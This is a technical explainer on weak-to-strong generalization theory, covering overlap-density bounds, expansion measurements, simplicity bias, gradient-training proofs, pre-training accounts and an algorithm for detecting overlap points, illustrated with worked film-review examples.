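Lang and colleagues report a clear case of the same problem. Their supervisor was a rule that labeled IMDb film reviews positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if it appeared less often. They trained two linear students on its labels. One used only the counts of individual words. It reproduced the rule where the rule applied and labeled every other review negative, for an overall accuracy of 50.1%. The other used the internal representations of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model, and reached 81.8%.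 Both students were trained on the same reviews and weak labels, so no property of the dataset alone could explain the difference.

They suggest looking for the student that fits the weak labels best while staying as robust as possible. *DC-W2S* (2026), a method for training models that grade the individual steps of biological reasoning, encourages this robustness during training. According to its theoretical analysis, enforcing robustness adds no complexity penalty to a standard bound on the error.

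### Where the overlap density comes in

The share of overlap points does not appear in the bound, although Shin and colleagues say in their abstract that they show the benefit is "a function of the overlap density". For example, one population of reviews might have 30% overlap points and another 3%. If each kind of review looks the same in both populations, and the student behaves the same on each kind, then $c$, $\varepsilon_2$, $d$ and $v$ are also the same, so the theorem gives the same bound for both.

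The wording is part of the difficulty. When Shin and colleagues interpret the theorem, they write of the overlap density expanding and of the student's error in the overlap density. In both cases, "overlap density" means the set of overlap points, not the share of the data they make up.

One share does matter for the overall gain, but it is the share of hard-only points. The student's improvement on those points contributes

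$$p_{\text{hard}}\big(\varepsilon_2 - \text{err}(f, y \mid D_{\text{hard only}})\big)$$

to its overall accuracy. If 30% of the reviews are hard-only and the student's error on them falls from 0.4 to 0.04, it gains 10.8 percentage points. If overlap points replaced two-thirds of the hard-only points in both training and testing, the gain would be only 3.6 points, even though the overlap density had risen.

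Connecting the theorem to overlap density requires an argument about training, because the theorem describes a whole population and a student learns from a finite sample. Lang and colleagues first relate the student's true error to its disagreement with the weak labels across the population, then leave the effects of sample size to standard results. For overlap points, such a result would depend on how many are in the training set, which is the quantity Shin and colleagues emphasize when they introduce the mechanism. In a typical bound, the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the sample size. With 10,000 training examples, raising the overlap density from 3% to 30% increases the overlap points from 300 to 3,000 and cuts that uncertainty by a factor of about three.

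The share of overlap points can also matter because ordinary training fits the student to the dataset as a whole. Suppose the student's disagreements with the weak labels on easy-only and overlap points together make up 3% of the data. If 30% of the data are overlap points, the student disagrees with at most a tenth of their labels. If only 3% are overlap points, it could disagree with all of their labels, and $v$ could be 0. The theorem is compatible with both arguments, but Shin and colleagues prove neither. Oh and colleagues do include the shares of different kinds of example in their analysis of gradient training.

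Neither argument involves $c$, which depends on the variety of the overlap points. A dataset with many overlap points could have a $c$ of 0.2 if half of them repeat the insomnia joke, while one with far fewer could have a $c$ of 1 if its jokes matched those in the mislabeled hard-only reviews. In practice, more overlap points will probably cover more of the hard patterns, but that depends on where the data come from.

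### When the supervisor abstains

Some supervisors leave difficult examples unlabeled. The rule based on "incredible" and "horrible" gives no label to a review that contains neither word. In Theorem D.2, Shin and colleagues adapt the result about unlabeled examples to this situation. Let $T_i$ be the unlabeled examples of class $i$. Then

$$\text{err}(f, y \mid T_i \cap D_{\text{hard only}}) \le P(f \text{ not } \eta\text{-robust} \mid T_i \cap D_{\text{hard only}}) + \max\left(q,\ \frac{\text{err}(f, f_{\text{weak}} \mid S_i \cap D_{\text{overlap}})}{c(1-\varepsilon_1)}\right)$$

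Expansion now runs in the other direction, from the unlabeled hard-only points to the correctly labeled overlap points. The student must also be robust on the hard-only points. If the student gets many of those points wrong, it must also get their overlap neighbors wrong, and so disagree with the correct labels there.

Suppose the student disagrees with 6% of the labels on overlap points, $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.05, $c$ is 0.8, $q$ is close to 0 and the student is robust everywhere. Its error on hard-only points is then at most $0.06/(0.8 \times 0.95)$, or about 8%. If the student is not robust on 5% of those points, the bound rises to about 13%. If $c$ is 0.3 instead and the student is again robust everywhere, the bound is 21%.

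In this case, a student can copy every label it receives and still do well on hard-only points, because those points have no labels and so no supervisor mistakes to copy. Discarding the weak model's least confident labels might create this situation, if those are the labels on hard-only points.

### Attempts to measure expansion and robustness

Shin and colleagues assume that $c$ is large enough and the student is robust enough, but they do not choose a neighborhood function or estimate either quantity for their real datasets. Lang and colleagues estimated $c$ in the IMDb experiment.

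Checking every subset for expansion is computationally infeasible in general, and a finite sample may contain no pairs of neighbors. Lang and colleagues therefore generated the neighbors. For each mislabeled review, a paraphrasing model and GPT-4 wrote a version with the same meaning that the rule would label correctly. For example, "an incredible burden", which the rule takes as praise, became "a horrible burden". They trained the SentenceBERT student five times on different random subsets of the labeled reviews. Each time, they divided the share of rewritten reviews that the student got right by the share it got right among reviews that the rule had labeled correctly. They took the lowest of the five ratios as $c$.

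*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) later applied the theorem to outlining cell nuclei in brain images. The supervisor was a general-purpose segmentation model with some automatic cleanup, and the student was a model specialized for overlapping nuclei. Because the theorem is about classification, the researchers treated each nucleus as an example that a model gets either right or wrong. They measured both expansion and robustness, and found that the student was not robust on 15% of the examples.

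| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews | Cell nuclei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured $c$ | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Error rate of the weak labels | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Bound on the student's error | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Student's actual error | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.16 |

On the reviews, the bound distinguished the class where the student improved on its labels from the class where it did not. The actual errors are from the worst of the five runs; averaged over the runs, the student also did slightly better than the rule on positive reviews. This is encouraging evidence for the framework but not a guarantee, because Lang and colleagues left out the robustness term when they computed these bounds, and the five trained students may not include the one with the worst expansion.

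The cell nuclei study describes its bound as reasonably close to the actual error. But the bound is well above the error rate of the weak labels, so the theorem did not predict any improvement. Even for a perfectly robust student, the formula would have given a bound of about 0.24. The theorem is consistent with the student's small gain, but it would also be consistent with the student doing worse than its supervisor.

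Neither measurement concerns expansion from overlap points to hard-only points. "An incredible burden" is not a hard-only point because it contains an easy pattern, one that misleads the rule. The closest match to hard-only points is the set of IMDb reviews that the rule left unlabeled, about 94% of the total. Lang and colleagues measured expansion from these reviews to the correctly labeled ones and found a $c$ of 0.16 for negative reviews and 0.75 for positive ones. A tighter bound that also uses expansion to the mislabeled reviews limited the student's error to 0.37 and 0.33, respectively. The actual errors were 0.16 and 0.29.

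Less direct evidence suggests that neighbors also matter in larger models. *Disentangling Latent Shifts of In-Context Learning with Weak Supervision* (2024) examined a Llama 3 model trained on weak labels for a collection of language tasks. Corrections became rarer as the distance to the nearest correctly labeled example increased, with a correlation of −0.968. We would expect this pattern if corrections spread between neighbors, but it doesn't give a value for $c$.

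### A limit on error, not on capability

Theorem 4.1 could easily be misread as showing that the student cannot become good at hard-only points when there is little overlap. If that were true, developers could prevent a model from acquiring a dangerous skill by keeping the relevant overlap points out of its training data, and they could treat a large gain from low-overlap data as a warning sign.

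The theorem only puts an upper limit on the student's error, so a weak guarantee does not show that the student is inaccurate. For example, a student that corrects 90% of the wrong labels on hard-only points and makes no new mistakes has an error of 0.04 when $\varepsilon_2 = 0.4$. If expansion is poor and the only known value of $c$ is 0.3, the bound for that same student is 0.52, which is too weak to be useful (see the bottom row of the table of bounds).

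Without any overlap points, the theorem would imply nothing about the student. A pretrained model may already have learned the hard pattern from other text and might need only a few labels to apply it to the task.

Proving a ceiling on the student's accuracy would require a lower bound on its error. A simple bound follows from counting. The student can correct a wrong label only by disagreeing with it, so its error on hard-only points is at least $\varepsilon_2 - d$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is the weak model's error rate on those points and $d$ is the fraction of them on which the student disagrees with the weak model's label. If the weak model is wrong on 40% of them and the student disagrees with its labels on only 12%, the student must be wrong on at least 28%. This bound holds at any overlap density and depends on how the student behaves after training. To show that scarce overlap data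 prevents a student from learning a skill, someone would have to prove that every student trained on such data makes many mistakes, regardless of what it learned in pretraining. Neither Lang and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues prove such a result.

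## When gradient training learns the hard pattern

The main objection to the overlap account is that a student can fit the weak label on an overlap point using only the easy pattern, such as the word "dreadful", and ignore the joke. The evidence for this objection is older than research on weak-to-strong generalization.

### Why a network might ignore the hard pattern

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a set of images in which every example was in effect an overlap point. Half of each image was a handwritten digit and the other half was a photograph. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to identify the class. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random left their predictions unchanged, while swapping the digits reduced their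 accuracy to chance. The photographs were still learnable, since one of the four networks reached 95.4% accuracy on the car-or-truck task alone.

Researchers call this preference for simple patterns *simplicity bias*. It can persist when the simple pattern is less reliable. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the simple feature allowed 95% accuracy and each of the complex ones allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95%, even after a search over learning rates and other training settings. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later rigorously defined the bias and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

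Weak labels make the problem worse. In that dataset, the complex features predicted the training labels better than the simple one did. But if the weak model ignores the hard pattern (assumption A2), the easy pattern determines every weak label on the overlap points, including the wrong ones. The hard pattern matches only the correct labels, which are 95% of the weak labels on those points when $\varepsilon_1 = 0.05$. A student that already uses the easy pattern therefore cannot fit the weak labels more accurately by learning the hard one.

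Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, explained how training comes to neglect a useful pattern. With the usual loss for classification, each example pushes on the network with a strength of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the label. The strength is 0.5 for an example the network is undecided about. Once the easy pattern alone has raised $p$ to 99%, the strength is 0.01, and the network learns almost nothing more from the example about its other patterns. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described frequent features slowing the learning of rarer ones.

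Pezeshki and colleagues proved a version of this for networks that they treat as linear in their parameters. If $s_1$ is the strength of the stronger of two coupled features and $z_2^*$ is the trained network's response to the weaker one, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so making the stronger feature even stronger reduces what the network learns about the other. Their remedy is to penalize large outputs, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that its examples stop teaching.

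Later results are less one-sided. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returned to the digits and photographs and reported that networks generally do attend to the photograph, if one takes the top ranks in a spectral analysis as the most important features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, modeled a learner that moves to a complex pattern once there is enough data to justify it. Let $L$ be the number of bits needed to describe a predictor and $D$ the number of bits per label that it wastes through imperfect prediction. The learner switches from the easy pattern to the hard one when the number of examples $N$ satisfies

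$$N > \frac{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{easy}}}{D_{\text{easy}} - D_{\text{hard}}}$$

If the hard pattern requires 1,000 extra bits and saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch comes at 10,000 examples. But on weak labels that depend only on the easy pattern, the hard pattern saves nothing, so no amount of data would cause the switch.

That model describes where an ideal learner ends up. A real student starts with neither pattern, and early in training both help reduce the loss.

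### A student that learns both patterns

Oh and colleagues analyzed that process for small convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every patch of an input. Each data point has three patches in random order, two with signals and one with Gaussian noise. The easy signal for label $y$ is a fixed vector $\mu_y$. The hard signal is either $\nu_y$ or $-\nu_y$, with equal probability. An easy-only point has two easy signals, a hard-only point has two hard signals, and an overlap point has one of each.

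The weak model is linear. It multiplies each patch by the same weights and adds up the results. Any weight that helps it on $\nu_y$ hurts it equally on $-\nu_y$, so every such model is wrong on exactly half of the hard-only points. Shin and colleagues had to assume that the supervisor cannot use the hard pattern. Here the supervisor's architecture keeps it at chance on these points even though it receives the hard signal.

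The strong model has two layers and uses ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. Some units can respond to $\nu_y$ and others to $-\nu_y$, so some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. But the strong model could also reproduce its linear supervisor exactly, using pairs of units with opposite weights, since $\text{ReLU}(a) - \text{ReLU}(-a) = a$. It can therefore fit the weak labels perfectly without learning the hard pattern, and whether it learns that pattern depends on gradient descent.

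Two of the conditions in the proofs concern the mix of examples. Write $\|\mu\|$ and $\|\nu\|$ for the strengths of the easy and hard signals, $\sigma$ for the scale of the noise, $T$ for the maximum number of training steps and $C$ for a large constant. Condition C5 makes the easy signals easier to learn:

$$(2p_{\text{easy}} + p_{\text{overlap}})\,\|\mu\|^2 \ge C\,p_{\text{overlap}}\,\|\nu\|^2$$

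The left side combines how often easy signals appear with how strong they are, and the right side does much the same for the hard signals on overlap points. C5 also requires enough data for both models to learn the easy signals. Condition C6 requires enough overlap points:

$$p_{\text{overlap}} \ge C \max\left(p_{\text{hard}},\ \frac{\sigma\|\mu\|\sqrt{\log T}}{\|\nu\|^2}\right)$$

Overlap points must outnumber hard-only points by a wide margin, and there must be more of them if the hard signal is faint.

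Counting the hard signals explains C6. Take 100 examples with 30 overlap points and 30 hard-only points, the proportions in the paper's simulation. The overlap points contain 30 hard signals, nearly all with correct labels. The hard-only points contain 60, half with correct labels and half with wrong ones. At the start of training, every example pushes with a strength of 0.5. Suppose the student later assigns 99% probability to the label on overlap points and 80% to the true label on hard-only points.

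| Push on the hard signal | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap points (toward the correct meaning) | 15 | 0.3 |
| Hard-only points with correct labels (toward the correct meaning) | 15 | 6 |
| Hard-only points with wrong labels (toward the wrong meaning) | 15 | 24 |

At first the correct meaning outweighs the wrong one by 30 to 15, so the student learns the hard signal. Later the wrong meaning outweighs the correct one by 24 to 6.3. The student does stop learning from the overlap points, as the objection predicts, but by then it has already learned from them. The result of further training depends on how much data there is.

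### Scarce data: memorizing the noise

With few examples, the student fits its labels mainly by memorizing each example's noise patch. It fits correct and wrong labels at a similar pace, so the strengths stay roughly balanced and the count continues to favor the correct meaning. The student ends up fitting all of its weak labels, including the wrong ones. Whether it is also accurate on new examples depends on

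$$Q = \frac{n\,p_{\text{overlap}}^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

where $n$ is the number of weakly labeled examples and $d$ is the number of coordinates in a patch. Above a certain value of $Q$, the student's error is close to zero. Statisticians call this *benign overfitting*, because memorizing the wrong labels does little harm. Below a similar value the overfitting is harmful, and the error is at least $0.12\,p_{\text{hard}}$. The supervisor's error is about $0.5\,p_{\text{hard}}$. The two thresholds differ only by a constant factor.

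In this model, both the number and the share of overlap points matter. The number of overlap points is $n\,p_{\text{overlap}}$, so $Q$ is proportional to their number times their share. A dataset of 1,000 examples with 30% overlap and one of 10,000 with 3% both contain 300 overlap points, but if everything else is equal, $Q$ is ten times larger for the smaller dataset. The signal grows with the number of overlap points, while the interference from memorized noise grows with the square root of the dataset's size. If the overlap density is halved, the student needs four times as many examples to reach the same $Q$.

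### Abundant data: early correction, later loss

With plenty of examples, the student learns both signals before it has memorized much noise. Oh and colleagues proved that at some early step it predicts the true label of every training example, including those with wrong weak labels. By then it has learned the hard signal only weakly, because under C5 that signal grows more slowly than the easy one. But little else in a hard-only point favors either label, so even a weakly learned hard signal is enough for the student to predict the correct one.

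Their proof does not cover training beyond this point. In simulations, further training often brought the student's accuracy back down to about its supervisor's level or below. They attribute this to the shift in strengths shown in the table, but have not proved it rigorously.

The simulations used 40% easy-only, 30% overlap and 30% hard-only points. The supervisor, trained on 5,000 true labels, scored 85.1%, which is about the best that can be expected of a linear model on this mix.

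| Weakly labeled examples | $Q$ | Student's accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.5 | stays close to the supervisor's, although the student fits all its training labels |
| 2,000 | 13.5 | ends above the supervisor's |
| 20,000 | 135 | nearly perfect early on, then falls |

With equal shares of overlap and hard-only points, these simulations do not satisfy C6 for any $C$ above 1. The gain appeared anyway, so C6 is probably stricter than necessary.

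The researchers also tried real images of handwritten digits. They dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their brightness, replaced the border of each image with noise, and joined pairs of digits that were both even or both odd. The task was to tell even pairs from odd pairs. A pair with one bright and one dim digit is an overlap point, and about 48% of pairs should be overlap points if all digits are equally common. The supervisor was a small network trained on 500 true labels, and the student was a larger convolutional network.

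| Weakly labeled examples | Supervisor | Student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.06% | 84.62% | −1.44 |
| 1,000 | 85.93% | 88.34% | +2.41 |
| 1,500 | 86.42% | 88.46% | +2.04 |
| 2,000 | 86.69% | 87.44% | +0.75 |
| 2,500 | 85.86% | 86.55% | +0.69 |

The gain rises and then shrinks, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weak. Each figure averages five runs, and the student's accuracy typically varied by one to four points between runs. The supervisor also did better than chance on the hard-only points. About 36% of pairs should have two dim digits, so a model that guessed on those pairs would score at most about 82%.

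### When to stop training

Burns and colleagues had already seen students improve and then decline, but they needed true labels to find the best time to stop training. EleutherAI used held-out weak labels instead. These would be a poor guide in Oh and colleagues' setting, because a perfect student would agree with only 85% of them, while an exact copy of the supervisor would agree with all of them.

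The later decline may not be inevitable. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,600 correctly labeled images and 1,400 pictures of cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorized the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had fitted every random label, and stopping early gave no visible benefit. The result was similar when the randomly labeled images were also cats and dogs.

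This suggests that a large student might be safe to train to the end, but the SciQ experiment showed that random labels are an easier case than a supervisor's systematic mistakes. Many of Burns and colleagues' students got worse as training continued, even though they were large networks.

### When the student already has the hard pattern

Oh and colleagues' student starts from random weights, while the students in language experiments are pretrained on large amounts of text. If a pretrained student can already recognize irony, training on weak labels does not have to teach it that ability, and simplicity bias is much less of an obstacle. But in that case, the student may not have learned the hard pattern from the overlap points.

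Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyzed such a student alongside their work on ridge regression. The quantity to predict is a sum of two parts,

$$y = \sigma_e(x \cdot \beta_e) + \sigma_h(x \cdot \beta_h)$$

where $\beta_e$ and $\beta_h$ are perpendicular directions in the input. The function $\sigma_e$ has a linear trend, so a single gradient step reveals the easy direction. The function $\sigma_h$ has none, which makes the hard direction much more difficult to find. As an example, they describe holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy but specific to the task, while logical reasoning is hard but useful in many tasks.

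The teacher starts from random weights and takes one gradient step on true labels, which teaches it the easy direction but not the hard one. The student's weights already contain the hard direction from pre-training, and one step on the teacher's labels adds the easy one. Moniri and Hassani warn that too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard direction.

In this model, the hard pattern comes entirely from pre-training. The teacher's labels reflect only the easy part of each input, and the two parts vary independently, so the labels contain no information about the hard direction, even though every input has both parts and could be called an overlap point. The overlap mechanism works only when the two patterns are clues to the same answer, as "dreadful" and the joke are. When a task needs two skills that each contribute something different, a supervisor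 with only one of them cannot teach the other this way. Moniri and Hassani's theorem also concerns the directions in the student's weights after one step, and does not show that the student's error is lower than the teacher's.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) follows training over many steps. The student must predict a reward that is a sum of contributions from several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input. Its supervisor is a small model that has learned one of these tasks well. Pre-training has narrowed that task's direction down to a small subspace but has not identified the direction itself. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in this subspace and trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's answers. If the subspace has $s$ dimensions, $s^{3/2}$ examples are enough to find the direction, up to logarithmic factors.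 The student also largely keeps the directions for its other tasks, provided each of them has sufficiently more neurons than the supervisor's task, a sufficiently small weight in the reward, or both.

In a simulation with 1,024 input dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace, many of the student's neurons for the target task reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the correct direction (1 would be perfect) within 10,000 steps. The neurons for a second task kept their alignment of about 1. With ordinary fine-tuning on true labels and inputs from the whole space, the second task's neurons drifted toward the target task's direction before the student had learned the target task.

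This is a different kind of gain from the one Shin and colleagues study. The weak labels elicit an ability the supervisor already has, and the guarantee never puts the student's alignment error on that task below the supervisor's. The student outperforms the supervisor because it retains other abilities from pre-training that the supervisor never had. The analysis does not distinguish overlap points from other examples.

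Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made the strongest case for pre-training. Their model has a single hard direction and no separate easy pattern. A student that starts from random weights fails to learn this direction, even from true labels, if the number of examples grows only in proportion to the input dimension. They represent pre-training as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabeled data vary the most. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, training on weak labels keeps the student near the correct one.

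However, the theorem does not show that training on weak labels makes the student better than its supervisor. Its upper bound on the student's final squared distance from the correct direction is at least $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\phi$ measures how much the supervisor's errors distort the gradient and $\mu$ measures the pull toward the correct direction. If the supervisor is inside the region, the same inequalities bound its squared distance by $\phi^2/\mu^2$, so the theorem guarantees no gain. If the supervisor is outside the region, the student was already closer to the correct direction when training began.

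Their experiments are more persuasive. They took 154 checkpoints saved during the pre-training of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, two openly available language models, and trained each checkpoint on weak labels for reward modeling. Students from the earliest checkpoints, for example roughly the first 15 of Pythia's, did not surpass their supervisor. Later ones did, and the improvement eventually leveled off. How easily a linear classifier could read the relevant concept from a checkpoint predicted the student's performance better than pre-training loss did. For Pythia on a harmlessness dataset, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance.

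Each student was a frozen network with a trained linear layer on top, so the network must have already represented any hard pattern the student used before training on the weak labels. But the linear layer still had to learn from those labels which answer each pattern indicates. A student might recognize mock praise from pre-training and still need reviews such as the "dreadful" one to learn that mock praise goes with a negative label. Both accounts would then be right, because the student would get the pattern from pre-training and learn from overlap points which label it indicates.

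### What the proofs add to the objection

Oh and colleagues' proofs show that simplicity bias does not always prevent a student from learning the hard pattern on overlap points, even if it starts from scratch and could copy its supervisor. They do not show that a language model will learn it too. The student in the proofs adds up a separate contribution from each patch, so whatever it learns about a hard signal on an overlap point applies unchanged to a hard-only point. This gives it much of the robustness that the expansion bound assumes. In a language model, though, the word "dreadful" can change how the network processes the joke that follows. The proofs also use signals that are perpendicular to each other and to the noise, with hard signals that a single unit can detect, and irony is unlikely to be so simple.

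The three analyses of pre-training answer the objection differently. In them, pre-training has already given the student the hard pattern or its rough location, so the student does not need to discover it from scratch. These analyses assume Gaussian inputs and represent pre-training in simple ways, such as by placing a direction or subspace in the student's weights.

None of these four papers varies the share of overlap points while training a pre-trained student, so they cannot show how much of a language model's gain depends on overlap. A direct test would keep the student and the number of examples fixed and replace overlap points with other examples. If the gain remained, pre-training alone could explain it. On real data, this test requires a way to tell which examples are overlap points.

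## How overlap points are detected

To test the overlap account on real data, experimenters need a way to sort examples into easy-only, hard-only and overlap points. A language model turns a film review, for example, into a long list of numbers, and nothing marks which numbers carry the easy pattern and which carry the hard one.

The models' answers don't separate easy-only points from overlap points either, because the easy pattern is enough for both models to do well on both kinds. Hard-only points could be identified by the weak model's frequent mistakes on them, but finding those mistakes requires true labels, which aren't available in a real application.

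Shin and colleagues therefore rely on two indirect signs. The weak model should be less confident on hard-only points, because it cannot use the only pattern they contain. Overlap points should resemble hard-only points more closely than easy-only points do, because they also contain a hard pattern. The overlap detection algorithm (Algorithm 2 in the paper) needs no true labels; it uses the first sign to find hard-only points and then searches the remaining examples for ones that resemble them.

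### The algorithm

1. Record the weak model's confidence in its label for each example $x_i$, meaning the highest probability it gives to any label:

$$c_i = \max_j P(f_{\text{weak}}(x_i) = j)$$

2. Sort these confidences and find the point where they jump. This gives a threshold, $\tau_{\text{hard}}$.
3. Treat every example with $c_i \le \tau_{\text{hard}}$ as hard-only.
4. Give each remaining example an *overlap score*, its greatest similarity to any of the hard-only examples:

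$$s_i = \max_{x_h \in D_{\text{hard only}}} |x_i \cdot x_h|$$

5. Sort the overlap scores and find a second jump, $\tau_{\text{overlap}}$.
6. Treat the examples with $s_i \ge \tau_{\text{overlap}}$ as overlap points and the rest as easy-only.

(The paper prints "arg max" in the first formula. That would return the most probable label instead of its probability, so it must be a slip for "max".)

The inner product $x_i \cdot x_h$ multiplies the matching coordinates of two examples and adds the results. It is large and positive when the examples point in similar directions, and large and negative when they point in opposite ones. The absolute value matters because the same type of pattern can favor either label. For instance, mock praise and mock complaint are both irony, but they might point in opposite directions.

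Taking the maximum means an overlap point has to resemble only one hard-only point. A review with the insomnia joke counts as overlap if any hard-only review contains a similar joke, even if the review is unlike every other ironic review in the dataset.

### Eight reviews by hand

The invented reviews below illustrate the algorithm. Each has two coordinates, one for sentiment words and one for irony, and negative numbers mean the reviewer disliked the film. The algorithm receives the confidences and coordinates but not the column of true kinds. The overlap scores use cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

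| | Review | True kind | Confidence | Coordinates | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "Dreadful from start to finish." | easy-only | 0.97 | (−3, 0) | 0.29 |
| B | "A wonderful film." | easy-only | 0.95 | (3, 0.3) | 0.19 |
| C | "Terrible acting, terrible script." | easy-only | 0.94 | (−3, −0.6) | 0.20 |
| D | "Dreadful. Doctors should prescribe it for insomnia." | overlap | 0.91 | (−2, −2) | 0.71 |
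| E | "Wonderful. It has ruined every other film for me." | overlap | 0.88 | (2, 1.5) | 0.60 |
| F | "Doctors should prescribe it for insomnia." | hard-only | 0.55 | (0, −2) | none |
| G | "It has ruined every other film for me." | hard-only | 0.52 | (0, 2) | none |
| H | "I will treasure the moment the lights came back on." | hard-only | 0.58 | (0.6, −2) | none |

The confidences, in order, are 0.52, 0.55, 0.58, 0.88, 0.91, 0.94, 0.95 and 0.97. One common way to choose a cut is to minimize the total squared distance between each value and its group's average. Cutting between 0.58 and 0.88 gives a total of 0.007. Moving E to the low group raises the total to 0.085, and moving H to the high group raises it to 0.108. The algorithm therefore treats F, G and H as hard-only.

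It then compares each of the other five reviews with those three. For D, the similarity to F is

$$\frac{|(-2)(0) + (-2)(-2)|}{2.83 \times 2} = 0.71$$

Its similarity to G is also 0.71 and its similarity to H is 0.47, so its overlap score is 0.71. The five scores in order are 0.19, 0.20, 0.29, 0.60 and 0.71. The best cut falls between 0.29 and 0.60, so the algorithm correctly picks D and E as the overlap points.

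### Finding the cuts

Shin and colleagues found both thresholds by binary segmentation, which splits a sequence at its best single break and can then split each part again. They used the Python package ruptures. According to LinkedEarth's guide, *Ruptures*, the package divides a series into homogeneous segments by choosing the breaks that minimize a cost. A second guide, also titled *Ruptures*, explains that users choose the cost and either fix the number of breaks or, if they do not know it, set a penalty. Shin and colleagues note that K-means clustering, which sorts values into a chosen number of groups, is another option.

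An automatic cut saves the experimenter from choosing a threshold for every dataset, but it does not establish that there are two groups. Suppose the confidences were 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and so on up to 1.00. Software that has to return one break and uses squared distances will cut this sequence in the middle, although no value stands apart from its neighbors. The second cut has the same problem, so in a dataset with no overlap points, the algorithm could still label some easy-only points as overlap because they look the most like hard-only ones. On the language datasets, the algorithm classified between 13% and 77% of the examples as overlap points, but these figures alone do not show that the groups are real.

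Even a sharp jump does not show what caused it. LinkedEarth similarly warns that the ruptures package detects statistical breaks in time series but does not identify the dynamics behind them.

### Measuring similarity

The theory behind the algorithm uses inner products, but on real data Shin and colleagues used absolute cosine similarity. They chose this after trying Euclidean distance, and after trying the mean, median and 75th percentile instead of the maximum. They do not report how these alternatives performed. They also suggest influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's predictions, as promising for future work. In his own account of the method, Shin describes the score as a distance, with overlap points close to the hard-only points.

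For neural networks, the team compared last-layer activations (the numbers a network computes just before its output) because these gave clearer signals than raw inputs. The activations presumably have to come from a model that can represent the hard pattern, since otherwise an overlap point would look like a point with only the easy pattern. In an experiment without neural networks, the team used raw inputs and got noisier results, which they attribute to less accurate detection.

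Unlike the inner product, cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors, so an example does not get a high score merely because its activations are large. But short vectors then count as much as long ones, which can cause problems when an example contains neither pattern.

If we add the review "Saw it on Tuesday with my brother," its coordinates might be (0.2, 0.1), close to zero in both directions, and its confidence 0.51. The algorithm has no category for examples with neither pattern, so it puts this low-confidence review among the hard-only points. Because the review leans slightly toward sentiment words, all five confident reviews then count as similar to it. Their overlap scores rise to between 0.89 and 0.98, and the easy-only review C now scores higher than the overlap review D. With plain inner products, the scores would not have changed, because the new review's small coordinates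 would produce small products.

Taking the maximum allows a single stray example to do so much damage. A mean or median over hundreds of hard-only points would hardly move, but it would also dilute the signal from an overlap point whose hard pattern matches only a few of them, and real hard patterns are probably quite varied.

### What Theorem 4.2 guarantees

Theorem 4.2 gives some mathematical support for the second sign, that overlap points resemble hard-only points more closely than easy-only points do. The theorem uses the Gaussian model from the artificial-data experiment, where $c$ is the variance of the noise in each coordinate, $d$ is the total number of coordinates and $\mu_{\text{hard}}$ is the center of the hard-only points labeled $+1$.

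Take one overlap, one easy-only and one hard-only point, all labeled $+1$, and call them $x_o$, $x_e$ and $x_h$. On average, the inner product of the easy-only point with the hard-only point is zero, because their centers have no nonzero coordinates in common. The overlap point and the hard-only point have the hard part in common, so

$$E[x_o \cdot x_h] - E[x_e \cdot x_h] = \|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^2$$

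A stronger hard pattern therefore makes detection easier. Noise can still reverse the order in individual cases. Writing $m$ for $\|\mu_{\text{hard}}\|^2$, the theorem limits how often this happens:

$$P(x_o \cdot x_h \le x_e \cdot x_h) \le \exp\left(-\min\left(\frac{3m^2}{16dc^2 + 18cm},\ \frac{m}{8c}\right)\right)$$

With $m = 10$, $d = 40$ and $c = 0.1$, the first fraction is $300/24.4 = 12.3$ and the second is 12.5, so the bound is $e^{-12.3}$, or about 0.000005. The table compares this with some less favorable cases, all with $m = 10$. The last column approximates the actual chance of a reversal by treating the difference between the two inner products as normally distributed.

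| Coordinates $d$ | Noise variance $c$ | Bound on the chance of a reversal | Approximate actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.000005 | below 0.000001 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.98 | 0.41 |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.14 |

A bound of 0.69 guarantees nothing useful, because a random ordering would be wrong only half the time. The bound is loose, however, and the actual chance of a wrong ordering in that case is about 17%. At a variance of 5, the noise level of Shin and colleagues' artificial data, a single comparison is only slightly better than a coin flip. As the last row shows, noise that is harmless with 40 coordinates becomes a problem with 4,000, because each extra coordinate adds noise to the inner product without making the hard pattern stronger.

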